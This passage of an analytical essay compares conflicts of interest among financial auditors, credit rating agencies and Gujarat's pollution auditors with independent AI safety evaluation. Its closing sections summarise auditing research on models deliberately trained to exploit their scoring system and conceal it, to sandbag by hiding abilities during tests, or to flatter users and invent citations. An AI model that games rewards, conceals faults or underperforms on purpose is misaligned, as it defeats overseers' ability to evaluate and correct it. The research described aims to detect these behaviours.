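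The levy has not protected the PCAOB from the body that sets it. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, down 9.4%, and the levy fell by 18.4% to $306 million (Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*). The inspections division lost $6 million, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’*. One board member argued in a PCAOB *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that if rising deficiency rates had justified a bigger budget, falling ones should justify a smaller one. Tying the budget to deficiency rates gives inspectors who want to keep their jobs a reason to find problems, and it lets anyone who wants a weaker inspector cite a run of lenient reports.

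Logothetis has said his first priority is to modernise inspections. He wants the PCAOB to use the firms' own internal assessments to decide which clients and which parts of their accounts need the closest look, and he has said it might then inspect more audits (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026)). An inspector that relied on these assessments would be least likely to look at problems the firms had missed or preferred not to record, although the firms do know where their riskiest work is.

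## Credit ratings: what happened when issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors for about sixty years, then began charging the borrowers they rate, so their work can be compared before and after the change. The same comparison is impossible for auditors, because companies were already paying their own auditors when good data on audits began.

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, which is a loan that investors can buy and sell. On Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D for default. Ratings of BBB− and above are "investment grade", and many institutions are not allowed to buy bonds rated lower. The borrower, or issuer, wants a high rating because investors will then accept a lower yield, the annual return on the bond.

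### From subscriptions to issuers' fees

John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, in a book on American railways. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that these ratings moved bond yields even though no regulation or investment mandate referred to them. Investors evidently bought the ratings because they contained useful information.

Selling ratings to investors became harder once fast photocopiers were common, because one subscriber could pass the ratings on to many others. Around 1970, the agencies started charging issuers and giving the ratings away. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, regard photocopying as only part of the explanation for this change. Charging issuers could also make ratings more accurate, because an agency paid by a company can use that company's confidential information.

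An issuer's fee depends mainly on how much it borrows. Jeon and Lovo put the typical fee for a new long-term corporate bond at 4 to 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount, or $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million bond. In 2008 S&P charged up to 4.25 basis points, with a minimum of $67,500 and special terms for frequent issuers (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). At the top rate, a company would pay $67,500 for a rating on a $100 million bond and $425,000 for one on a $1 billion bond, although the analysts would be studying the same company. Such fees track the rating's value to the issuer much more closely than the hours of work it takes.

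The timing of payment also matters. John Coffee, a law professor, told Congress in 2008 that an agency received one fee for explaining its model and indicating the likely rating, and a second for delivering the rating if the client still wanted it. If an issuer disliked the likely rating and declined to continue, the agency lost the second fee. The effect was similar to that of Fairly Trained's annual fee, which only successful applicants pay, even without a contractual bonus for a high rating.

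### S&P before and after 1974

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. For those four years, two similar agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Before July 1974, S&P's ratings were lower on average. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered an issuer's yield by roughly 10 basis points, which saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

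A general change in the economy can't easily explain this, because it should also have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds. A 1975 SEC rule, which made high ratings more valuable by using them to decide how much capital brokers needed, can't easily explain it either, because the rule applied to both agencies' ratings. However, S&P started from a stricter position, so it may have had more room to respond to the rule.

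A more serious rival explanation is that S&P got better information once issuers were paying, and that this information justified higher ratings. But its ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or had lower credit quality. Confidential information might well matter most for weak companies, so the credit-quality result fits both explanations. The result for high-fee bonds fits the conflict of interest better. S&P might also have raised its ratings to match its main competitor's scale.

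This is good evidence that the payer affected the level of the ratings, but weaker evidence that the ratings became less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before 1974. Settling that would require checking which agency's ratings better predicted defaults.

### What a third agency did to the other two

Becker and Milbourn did look at defaults, in a study of how ratings by S&P and Moody's changed as a smaller agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. If competition improves ratings, those by S&P and Moody's should have improved most in the industries where Fitch gained most.

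Credit ratings got worse. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share of an industry's ratings was associated with a one-step upgrade (from A− to A, for instance) for about one firm in five. Ratings also became less closely related to bond yields. When Fitch's share was low, firms below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms above it. When its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely, so investors could infer much less about default risk from whether a firm was rated investment grade.

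The size of the effect varies a good deal between tests. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with itself over time, the effect shrank to an upgrade for one firm in nine and was only marginally significant. For individual bonds, it was an upgrade for about one in seventeen.

Ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch was strong as in others, which counts against the possibility that Fitch grew fastest where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn's explanation is that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which weakened its incentive to protect that reputation. Those profits act as a bond, like the quasi-rents from an auditor's other clients.

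Later work makes the conclusion less secure. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, repeated the analysis with controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Results from other markets are also mixed. When S&P began rating insurers, which only A. M. Best had rated until then, it applied stricter standards than Best did. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after the Canadian agency DBRS did. Adding a competitor to an issuer-pays market doesn't consistently improve or worsen ratings.

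### Better ratings for better customers

The worst failures came in structured debt. A bank pools thousands of loans and sells the income from them in layers, or tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs losses first, so the top one can get an AAA rating even if the loans are risky. Jeon and Lovo report that about 60% of structured products worldwide had AAA ratings, compared with under 1% of corporate bond issues. In its 2007 model, Fitch assumed that house prices would keep rising, and a 2% fall would have made the model fail. Prices fell by much more, and Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches.

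Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, tested whether rating agencies favoured issuers that gave them a lot of business. They used 672 deals from 1999 to 2011, nearly all European. Pairing each deal with each agency that had rated it gave 1,404 observations. For each deal, they converted the ratings of all its tranches into the extra yield investors normally demanded at those ratings, so a lower number meant better ratings. They then adjusted for loan quality, the deal's protections against loss, and fixed characteristics of the issuer.

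When an issuer and an agency did one standard deviation more business together, the extra yield implied by the agency's ratings was lower by 41% of the sample average. If the average were 100 basis points, the difference would be 41 basis points. The effect appeared at all three agencies and was larger for complicated deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006.

Causation could partly run the other way, with issuers taking more business to whichever agency already viewed their deals favorably. That would still reward the more lenient agency, so it wouldn't be much comfort to investors. There is also some evidence of how commercial considerations entered the rating process. In its lawsuit against S&P, the US Justice Department quoted a 2004 memorandum that gave "Client Value Managers", who looked after relationships with issuers, a role in discussing the rating criteria.

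Selling other services can create the same conflict of interest as charging for ratings. Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and another $1.2 billion from other services, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. The article discusses Baghai and Becker's study of India and concludes that income from other services remains a source of conflict. The study was possible only because India's regulator began requiring agencies to disclose such business in 2010. In most countries, fee contracts are private, as they are in AI evaluation.

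Some findings favour the agencies. Covitz and Harrison, whom Becker and Milbourn cite, found that between 1997 and 2002 concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P. Their study covers a period before the boom in structured debt, when Fitch was still small, so it contradicts the later results less directly than it seems to.

An agency that investors pay may do better. Cornaggia and Cornaggia compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers, and found that Rapid Ratings was quicker and more accurate. Some of the difference in speed is probably deliberate, since the large agencies have traditionally tried to keep ratings stable through short-term ups and downs. Investors can also have a conflict of interest. Someone who already owns a bond may not want the agency to downgrade it, just as a hospital that has installed an AI system may not want to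 hear that it leaks data.

### Shopping among honest raters

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves an A, and three agencies rate it independently, each equally likely to rate it one step too low, correctly, or one step too high. Their errors average zero, but the issuer sees all three ratings privately and publishes only the highest.

The published rating is too low only if all three agencies' ratings were too low, which has a probability of (1/3)³, or 1 in 27. It is too high if at least one agency's rating was too high, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or 19 in 27.

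| Published rating | One agency, always published | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| One step too low | 33% | 4% |
| Correct | 33% | 26% |
| One step too high | 33% | 70% |
| Average error | 0 | +0.67 steps |

The bias comes entirely from the issuer's choice, and it grows with the size of the agencies' errors. If the agencies were off by two steps instead of one, the average error would double to 1.33 steps. Skreta and Veldkamp used this point in 2009 to explain why ratings showed no obvious inflation until long after issuers began paying for them in the 1970s. Agencies nearly agree on simple bonds, so issuers gain little by choosing between them. Once issuers started selling very complicated assets, the agencies' forecasts diverged and shopping for ratings became worthwhile.

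Investors who knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies could subtract two thirds of a step from the rating. But they often don't know the number, and regulations that refer to AAA bonds include no such correction. Making issuers publish two ratings, as the EU does for structured debt, only partly solves the problem if the issuer can still consult three agencies and leave out the lowest rating. In the example, the average error of the best two ratings is a third of a step. It falls to zero only if the issuer has to publish every rating it obtains.

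Shopping matters less for ordinary corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P can rate them from public accounts and publish ratings of almost all of those sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. For structured debt, they need data from the issuer, which can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the data. Even for structured debt, the evidence for shopping is moderate. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in a study that Jeon and Lovo describe, found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded later, but over 80% of tranches had two or three ratings.

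### When reputation is enough

Agencies have always replied that inflated ratings would ruin their name. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, worked out when that reply holds. In their model an agency gets an imperfect private signal about whether an investment is good or bad, and the issuer pays only for a good rating. If the signal is bad, the agency gains by lying when:

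fee > chance the signal is right × chance a bad investment defaults × value of the agency's reputation

Suppose the fee is $100,000, the agency's signal is right 90% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of defaulting, and the agency's reputation is worth $1 million. Lying has an expected cost of $180,000, which is more than the fee, so the agency tells the truth. In a boom, the chance of default might fall to 5%, which would reduce the expected cost to $45,000. The agency would then lie because the fee is larger than the expected cost.

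A valuable customer has a similar effect. If a bad rating would also lose the agency $100,000 of profit on the issuer's future deals, the gain from lying rises to $200,000, which exceeds even the $180,000 cost of lying in normal times. The model also overstates how much reputation deters lying, because it assumes that after a default investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake. If they could tell only half the time, the cost in normal times would fall to $90,000, and the agency would lie for the $100,000 fee alone.

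In the model by Bolton and colleagues, some investors take ratings at face value. The more of these investors there are, the more an issuer gains from a high rating and the more an agency can charge for one. Bolton and colleagues also found that two agencies often served investors worse than one. A second agency adds information, but it also lets an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating turn to the other.

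*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) concluded that concern for reputation keeps an agency's ratings accurate only if a large enough part of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, an agency whose reputation is good enough always inflates its ratings, because it can make more money by exploiting the trust it earned through accuracy. If this is right, a reputation premium does not prove continuing quality, and a famous evaluator may need checking at least as much as an unknown one.

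Jeon and Lovo showed in earlier work that reputation can backfire for a new agency that must establish itself within a limited time to survive, because nobody can then trust its ratings to follow its private information. In Mariano's model, which they also describe, an agency unsure of its own information may repeat what everybody expects, since that is the safest way to look accurate. A young AI evaluator that gets a worrying result from a model everyone thinks is safe would face the same temptation.

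Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, are more optimistic about reputation and put more of the blame on regulators for relying on ratings. If a bank can hold less capital against an AAA bond, the rating is worth money whether or not it is accurate. Kisgen and Strahan found evidence of this effect in DBRS, whose ratings began to influence bond yields more after the SEC officially recognised the agency in 2003, especially around the investment-grade line. Official recognition also helps to explain why the three large agencies remained so powerful after 2008, despite their badly damaged reputations.

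### The plan to assign raters

In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three large agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, upfront fees remove the agencies' reason to inflate ratings. But issuers can still shop for a better rating, so Bolton and colleagues would also require publication of every rating an issuer requests. They warned that an agency paid upfront has less reason to invest in accuracy, and that somebody may have to oversee its methods.

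Others wanted to stop issuers from choosing their rating agency. Demos' *Reforming Rating Agencies* called this the first imperative of reform and quoted Senator Charles Schumer, who compared the existing system to "allowing students to pay for their grades".

In May 2010, the Senate approved a proposal by Senator Al Franken to change how structured debt got its first rating. The issuer would have to request the rating from a new board set up by the SEC. The board would choose a qualified agency, and the issuer would still pay. Agencies would no longer be able to win that work by pleasing issuers, and small agencies would get a chance to show that they were accurate. Issuers could still shop for additional ratings afterwards.

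In the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed that July, Congress left the plan to the SEC. The agency had to study the idea first, then set up an assignment system by rule, as it judged necessary or appropriate. According to the U.S. Code (2010), it had to use the Senate's version unless it decided that an alternative "would better serve the public interest".

In December 2012, the SEC's staff reported on the costs and benefits of three options, which the law firm Orrick lists as an assignment system, changes to an existing disclosure programme, and other ways of paying agencies. Under the disclosure programme, issuers of structured debt must share the data they give the agency they hire with other agencies, which can then publish their own ratings. The staff did not choose among the options. They recommended a roundtable discussion and, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC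 Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012), more research before the SEC decided anything.

The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013. It adopted a large set of rules for rating agencies in 2014 but did not include an assignment system, since the law let it decide whether one was necessary. The plan also had problems. A board that assigns work at random gives good and bad agencies the same income. To reward the good ones, it has to measure their accuracy, which takes years when bonds rarely default. There was also no evidence from bond markets that assignment worked, although a trial of randomly assigned pollution auditors was under way in Gujarat while Congress was debating the law.

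Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. This reduces the value of an inflated rating without the need for an assignment board. But private contracts and investment guidelines still refer to ratings, so issuers continue to want high ones.

### How far AI evaluation resembles this

Structured debt is a closer match for frontier AI than corporate bonds are. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the SEC examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business, and an evaluator of frontier models has even fewer possible clients. The models are complicated, and two competent evaluators using different prompts and tools can easily reach different conclusions, so a developer has more to gain by shopping around. The developer can often see results privately before deciding what to publish. An official designation like California's could also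 make an evaluator's opinion valuable for reasons unrelated to accuracy, as official designation seems to have done for DBRS.

Outsiders can do much less to correct a bad AI evaluation than a bad credit rating. If a company refuses to pay S&P, S&P can still rate it by reading its accounts, but Harrow can't test Bellwick's unreleased model without Bellwick's permission. The nearest equivalent to the SEC's disclosure programme would be a rule requiring a developer to give a qualified rival evaluator the same access as the one it hires. That would be harder to arrange than sharing loan data, because access to an unreleased model creates a security risk and takes up the developer's staff time.

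The largest difference between credit ratings and AI safety certifications is that ratings are easier to check against outcomes. A bond default has a date and a legal definition, and there have been enough defaults to compare outcomes for thousands of AAA and BB borrowers. An AI system can leak records or help an attacker without anyone noticing, and if someone does, people may disagree about whether the evaluator should have foreseen it.

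There are also too few cases to compare evaluators by how often the systems they certify fail. If 2% of the systems certified by one evaluator later fail badly, and 4% of those certified by another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,100 certificates from each. A certifier of ordinary business software might eventually issue that many, but an evaluator of frontier models never will. By the time a failure comes to light, the developer may also have replaced the model. The chance of exposure in the inequality above is therefore small, so the reputation at stake has to be very large to outweigh even a modest fee.

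One advantage AI has over bonds is that a second evaluator can repeat a test on the same model a week later, provided the developer has kept that version and gives the evaluator access. Nobody can rerun ten years of a borrower's history to see whether a rating was reasonable.

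## The Gujarat experiment: paying auditors from a common pool and checking their work

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of pollution auditing in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The others had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random and paid. The researchers then sent someone else to repeat the measurements, so they could compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual air and water pollution.

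### Auditors whom factories chose and paid

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit, because state inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the factory's wastewater and smoke, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, the factory hired and paid the auditor.

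The court tried to keep auditors honest. An audit team could audit at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, a much stricter limit than the EU's ten years for financial auditors. Teams had to renew their certification every two years, and auditors could lose it for filing false reports.

Audit prices suggested that these rules weren't working. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. An auditor could make money at those prices only by skipping some of the measurements. The board's officials thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

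### Readings just under the limit

To measure the auditors' accuracy, the researchers hired engineering colleges to visit factories unannounced and sample the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges were certified to audit a different, more polluting class of factory, so they weren't competing for these clients.

The legal limit for particulates in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. These are the readings for factories under the usual system, with the last row calculated from the others:

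| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the back-check readings did not, so the auditors were evidently making up readings that showed compliance without looking remarkable. The cluster alone would not prove cheating, because a factory that wants to spend as little as possible on cleaning its smoke would aim for that range. In that case, though, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

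Across all the pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, but in back-checks about 56% were. The paper uses this difference of 29 percentage points as its measure of false reports of compliance. A factory's pollution varies from day to day, so an honest reading will often differ from a later back-check. Honest differences should go in both directions, but the auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the back-checks.

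### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 factories subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts.

The researchers assigned the factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not switch to another to get a better report or a lower price.

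The factory also stopped paying its auditor. Instead, auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money the researchers had raised for the study. This was nearly twice the average market price, but was meant only to cover the cost of doing the work properly and leave a small profit.

The colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings at these factories, typically about ten days after the audit visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat. In the first year, the researchers set no penalty for poor results, although auditors might have guessed that they would not be invited back if their readings were inaccurate.

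In the second year, the researchers began paying for accuracy. For each pollutant, they calculated:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged the gaps for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then took the mean of the two averages. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly would score zero. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

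### The same auditors, more honest reports

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and the average understatement of pollution by about 70%. Some cheating continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, while only 14% of back-check readings fell there.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned them than when the factory had hired them. So the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors. It can't have come from spending the higher fees on better equipment either, because the firms could have used that equipment at all their factories.

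When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings directly with back-checks, the result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. They had far fewer back-checks than audit reports. Even so, the pattern strongly suggests that the auditors had known how to do accurate work all along.

### Cleaner factories, mostly the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small and could easily have been chance, so the 28% cut in air and water pollutants that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports needs some care. (J-PAL is the research network to which the four economists belong.)

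The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those factories had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the factories that cleaned up were the ones furthest above it. The board's penalties explain this. When its own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An honest audit was therefore unlikely to lead to either penalty for a factory slightly above the limit. AI developers will probably behave the same way and fix the problems whose disclosure would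 hurt them.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the figures are far from definitive, because they had to borrow estimates of the harm from pollution and left out some of the cost of reducing it.

### Which part did the work

The trial can't show how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Testing the parts separately would have needed a much larger sample.

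Pay for accuracy is the part of the new system whose separate effect is easiest to estimate, because it started a year after the rest. At the beginning of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at factories in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have changed at the same moment, but the increase is large and holds under different assumptions about the underlying trend.

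The evidence that back-checks work is weaker. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked some factories under the old system, which auditors had not expected. Auditors whose clients had recently been checked in this way became more accurate at other factories under the old system.

The accuracy bonus was probably too small to explain the improvement by itself. Taking and analysing the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the results, while the highest and lowest rates of pay differed by only 17,500 rupees. An auditor who had been inventing everything would have earned more that year by continuing to do so. Either the fear of losing future work mattered too, or many auditors were already taking samples and altering the results, so reporting the true results would not have raised their costs.

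Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor paid a high fee could pocket the money or share it with the factory. If factories could still choose their auditors, even an auditor subject to back-checks would have a reason to be known as lenient. Their reasoning is plausible, but it is not a result of the trial. The trial also doesn't show whether Senator Franken's plan for credit ratings, which had assignment but no back-checks, would have worked.

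### Did accurate auditors earn more?

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also used back-checks from factories that still hired their own auditors to examine whether more accurate auditors earned higher fees. Their 2013 paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?*, measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms. Fifteen understated pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. The worst was off by 1.5 standard deviations, but a few were close to the truth.

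An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 2,800 rupees more per audit than one at the 25th, or 12% of the average fee. With so few auditors, the difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% less to 36% more, so the data can't rule out that factories paid extra for inaccuracy.

Some accurate auditors stayed in business even though most factories wanted a low reading. The proposed explanation is that the regulator knew who they were. The head of the board told the researchers that the board could tell good auditors from bad ones. Hiring an auditor at the 75th percentile instead of the 25th was associated with 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders, after adjusting for how much pollution the board had previously found at the factory. A relatively clean factory might well pay for a trusted auditor to keep inspectors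 away.

If so, the fee rose with both reputation and accuracy, because the regulator had enough experience to connect the two. Hospitals buying Bellwick's software have no comparable experience with Harrow.

The auditors also sold consulting, and some earned far more from it than from auditing. In 2010, 44% of the factories under the old system hired an environmental consultant, at an average of 34,000 rupees. More accurate auditors seemed to earn more from this work as well, though the evidence is again weak. The trial changed how auditors were paid for audits but left factories free to hire consultants, so an assigned auditor could still hope for a consulting job.

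### What the regulator did with better information

More information doesn't automatically lead to more enforcement. Factories under the new audit system were 6 percentage points more likely to receive a costly penalty in a given year, against an average of 23%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A second, overlapping trial tested inspections by the board itself. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the trial covered 960 factories, 481 of which received extra inspections. The researchers guaranteed each of these 481 factories an inspection in the first quarter of the year and gave it a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The board could not choose which factories got the extra inspections.

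*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a working paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reported that inspectors cited these factories for violations more than twice as often as the others, but that the effect on more serious outcomes was weaker. The final version (2018) found that compliance rose only slightly. When the board chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it thought dirtiest as often as ten times. The extreme violators were the ones the board punished, and the random inspections found fewer of them. The researchers estimated that inspections the board targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

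This is a reason not to use random checks for everything. Random back-checks give an unbiased measure of auditors' accuracy, but a regulator looking for the worst factories should use what it already knows. But the board's knowledge was still poor, and the researchers estimated that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Later work suggests that how a regulator responds to information depends partly on who else can see it. In neighbouring Maharashtra, the regulator began publishing star ratings of large factories' emissions. J-PAL reports that, in pilot results, publicly rated factories became more likely to receive a legally actionable letter from the regulator. The ratings came from the regulator's own tests, so publication may have made it harder for the regulator to ignore results it already had.

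In Surat, 344 factories had devices that sent live emission readings to the board. Half of them, chosen at random, joined a market for pollution permits, and their emissions fell by 20% to 30% relative to the rest. Both groups had the devices, so the reduction came from how the authorities used the readings.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted the random assignment and the fixed fee in 2015, after waiting three years for the court's approval. New software assigns auditors to factories, so board officials have no say in the choice. But the state had not adopted on-site back-checks by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a funder of the trial. 3ie reports that officials were reviewing the audit reports themselves. None of them explained why the state had not adopted back-checks, but 3ie suggests that the reason might be a shortage of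 staff and money or the influence of existing auditors.

So the 80% reduction came from a system that Gujarat did not fully adopt. Without back-checks, nobody can tell whether auditors are still reporting honestly. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, two other Indian states, considered similar reforms but did not make them.

In 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules bar auditors from having financial or family links with the factories they audit. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes a random process for assigning projects. But Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. Enforcement may be a bigger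 obstacle, since nearly half of the approved posts at state pollution boards were vacant.

### Repeating an AI evaluator's tests

Back-checking an AI evaluator would start with keeping a copy of the exact system it tested, including the safeguards around the model. Someone other than Bellwick would then pick a random share of Harrow's finished jobs and have a second evaluator repeat part of the work with the same access.

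Suppose Harrow sends Bellwick's model 40,000 hostile questions and reports 12 leaks. A back-checker sends another 40,000 questions of the same kind and finds 30. If both sets of questions were equally likely to provoke leaks, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap doesn't prove that Harrow was dishonest, because its questions might have been easier to resist. But if Harrow repeatedly reported too few leaks, and only for clients that could hire it again, the explanation would be much the same as in Gujarat.

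Repeating a test catches an evaluator that skipped work or skewed the results, but not a problem that neither evaluator thought to look for. Gujarat's rules listed the pollutants to measure, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI model can go wrong.

### Models with planted faults

One way around this is to have evaluators examine a model in which someone has planted a fault. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of humans.

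In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They gave four teams up to three days to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, all of which could examine the model's internal workings and training data. The fourth could only send it messages, which suggests that access mattered a great deal. The study tested only one model with one fault, so it can't establish a success rate for any of the teams.

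The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test that included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over five models, two of which had been trained to hide some of their abilities during testing. The other three had odd but harmless habits that might look suspicious. A team of three or four investigators spent 160 person-hours and classified one model correctly. It missed one of the two that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right.

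An evaluator that declared all five models harmless without examining them would have been right about three. Taylor and colleagues say they can't reliably estimate error rates from so few models and a single team.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) solved the problem of numbers by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of a model, four for each of 14 faults, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The four versions differed in how the researchers planted the fault and how they trained the model not to disclose it.

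The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write 25,000 tokens while investigating each model. It then made ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the fault 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI model to generate a wide range of text for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

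Extra evidence sometimes made the agent worse. When it could read summaries of tests run by Petri, an existing auditing program, its success rate fell to 30.9%. It questioned the target model about a third as often, and much of that questioning followed leads from the summaries. A human evaluator who starts from the developer's own test results could make the same mistake.

AuditBench measures tools, and it would need changes to test evaluators fairly. Every model in it has a planted fault, so an evaluator isn't penalized for raising false alarms. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since a certifier has to reach one conclusion. An evaluation firm could take a stricter version, but we can't infer from the agent's published results how METR, Apollo or Schellman would do.

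### Why planted faults may be a poor guide to real ones

Planting a fault can leave traces that a real one would not. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that asking a model whether it has any surprising beliefs often reveals a planted one, because the training documents described the belief as surprising. An evaluator that knew this would score well without being any better at finding real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their narrow training may change only a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a fault that developed during ordinary training could be more spread out.

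The difficulty also depends heavily on how researchers make the model. Averaged across tools, AuditBench's agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 faults. Nobody knows which group is more like a future frontier model.

Some planted faults may be harder to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to hide abilities, as a malicious developer might, and say that faults arising by accident could be easier to spot. A low score on planted faults could therefore understate how well an auditor finds real ones.

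Training a fault into a model can damage the rest of the model, making it a poor stand-in for a capable one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether the altered model still has its general abilities and whether its reasoning still looks natural. Earlier projects mostly reported only how often the planted behaviour appeared. Of its five measures, the 2026 paper found only this one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

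A more basic problem is that these tests measure whether an evaluator can find a fault, not whether it would report one, which was the main problem in Gujarat. Harrow could do very well in a contest with no client and then soften its findings about Bellwick to keep the contract.

A test could check whether an evaluator both finds and reports faults if the evaluator believed it was doing a normal paid job. A developer might agree to submit a model with a planted fault as though it were an ordinary release, while the test's organiser held a sealed description of the fault. This would resemble Gujarat's unannounced back-checks more closely. It would be hard to arrange often for frontier models, because evaluators know those systems well and may notice an altered one.

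### What it would take to compare scores with fees

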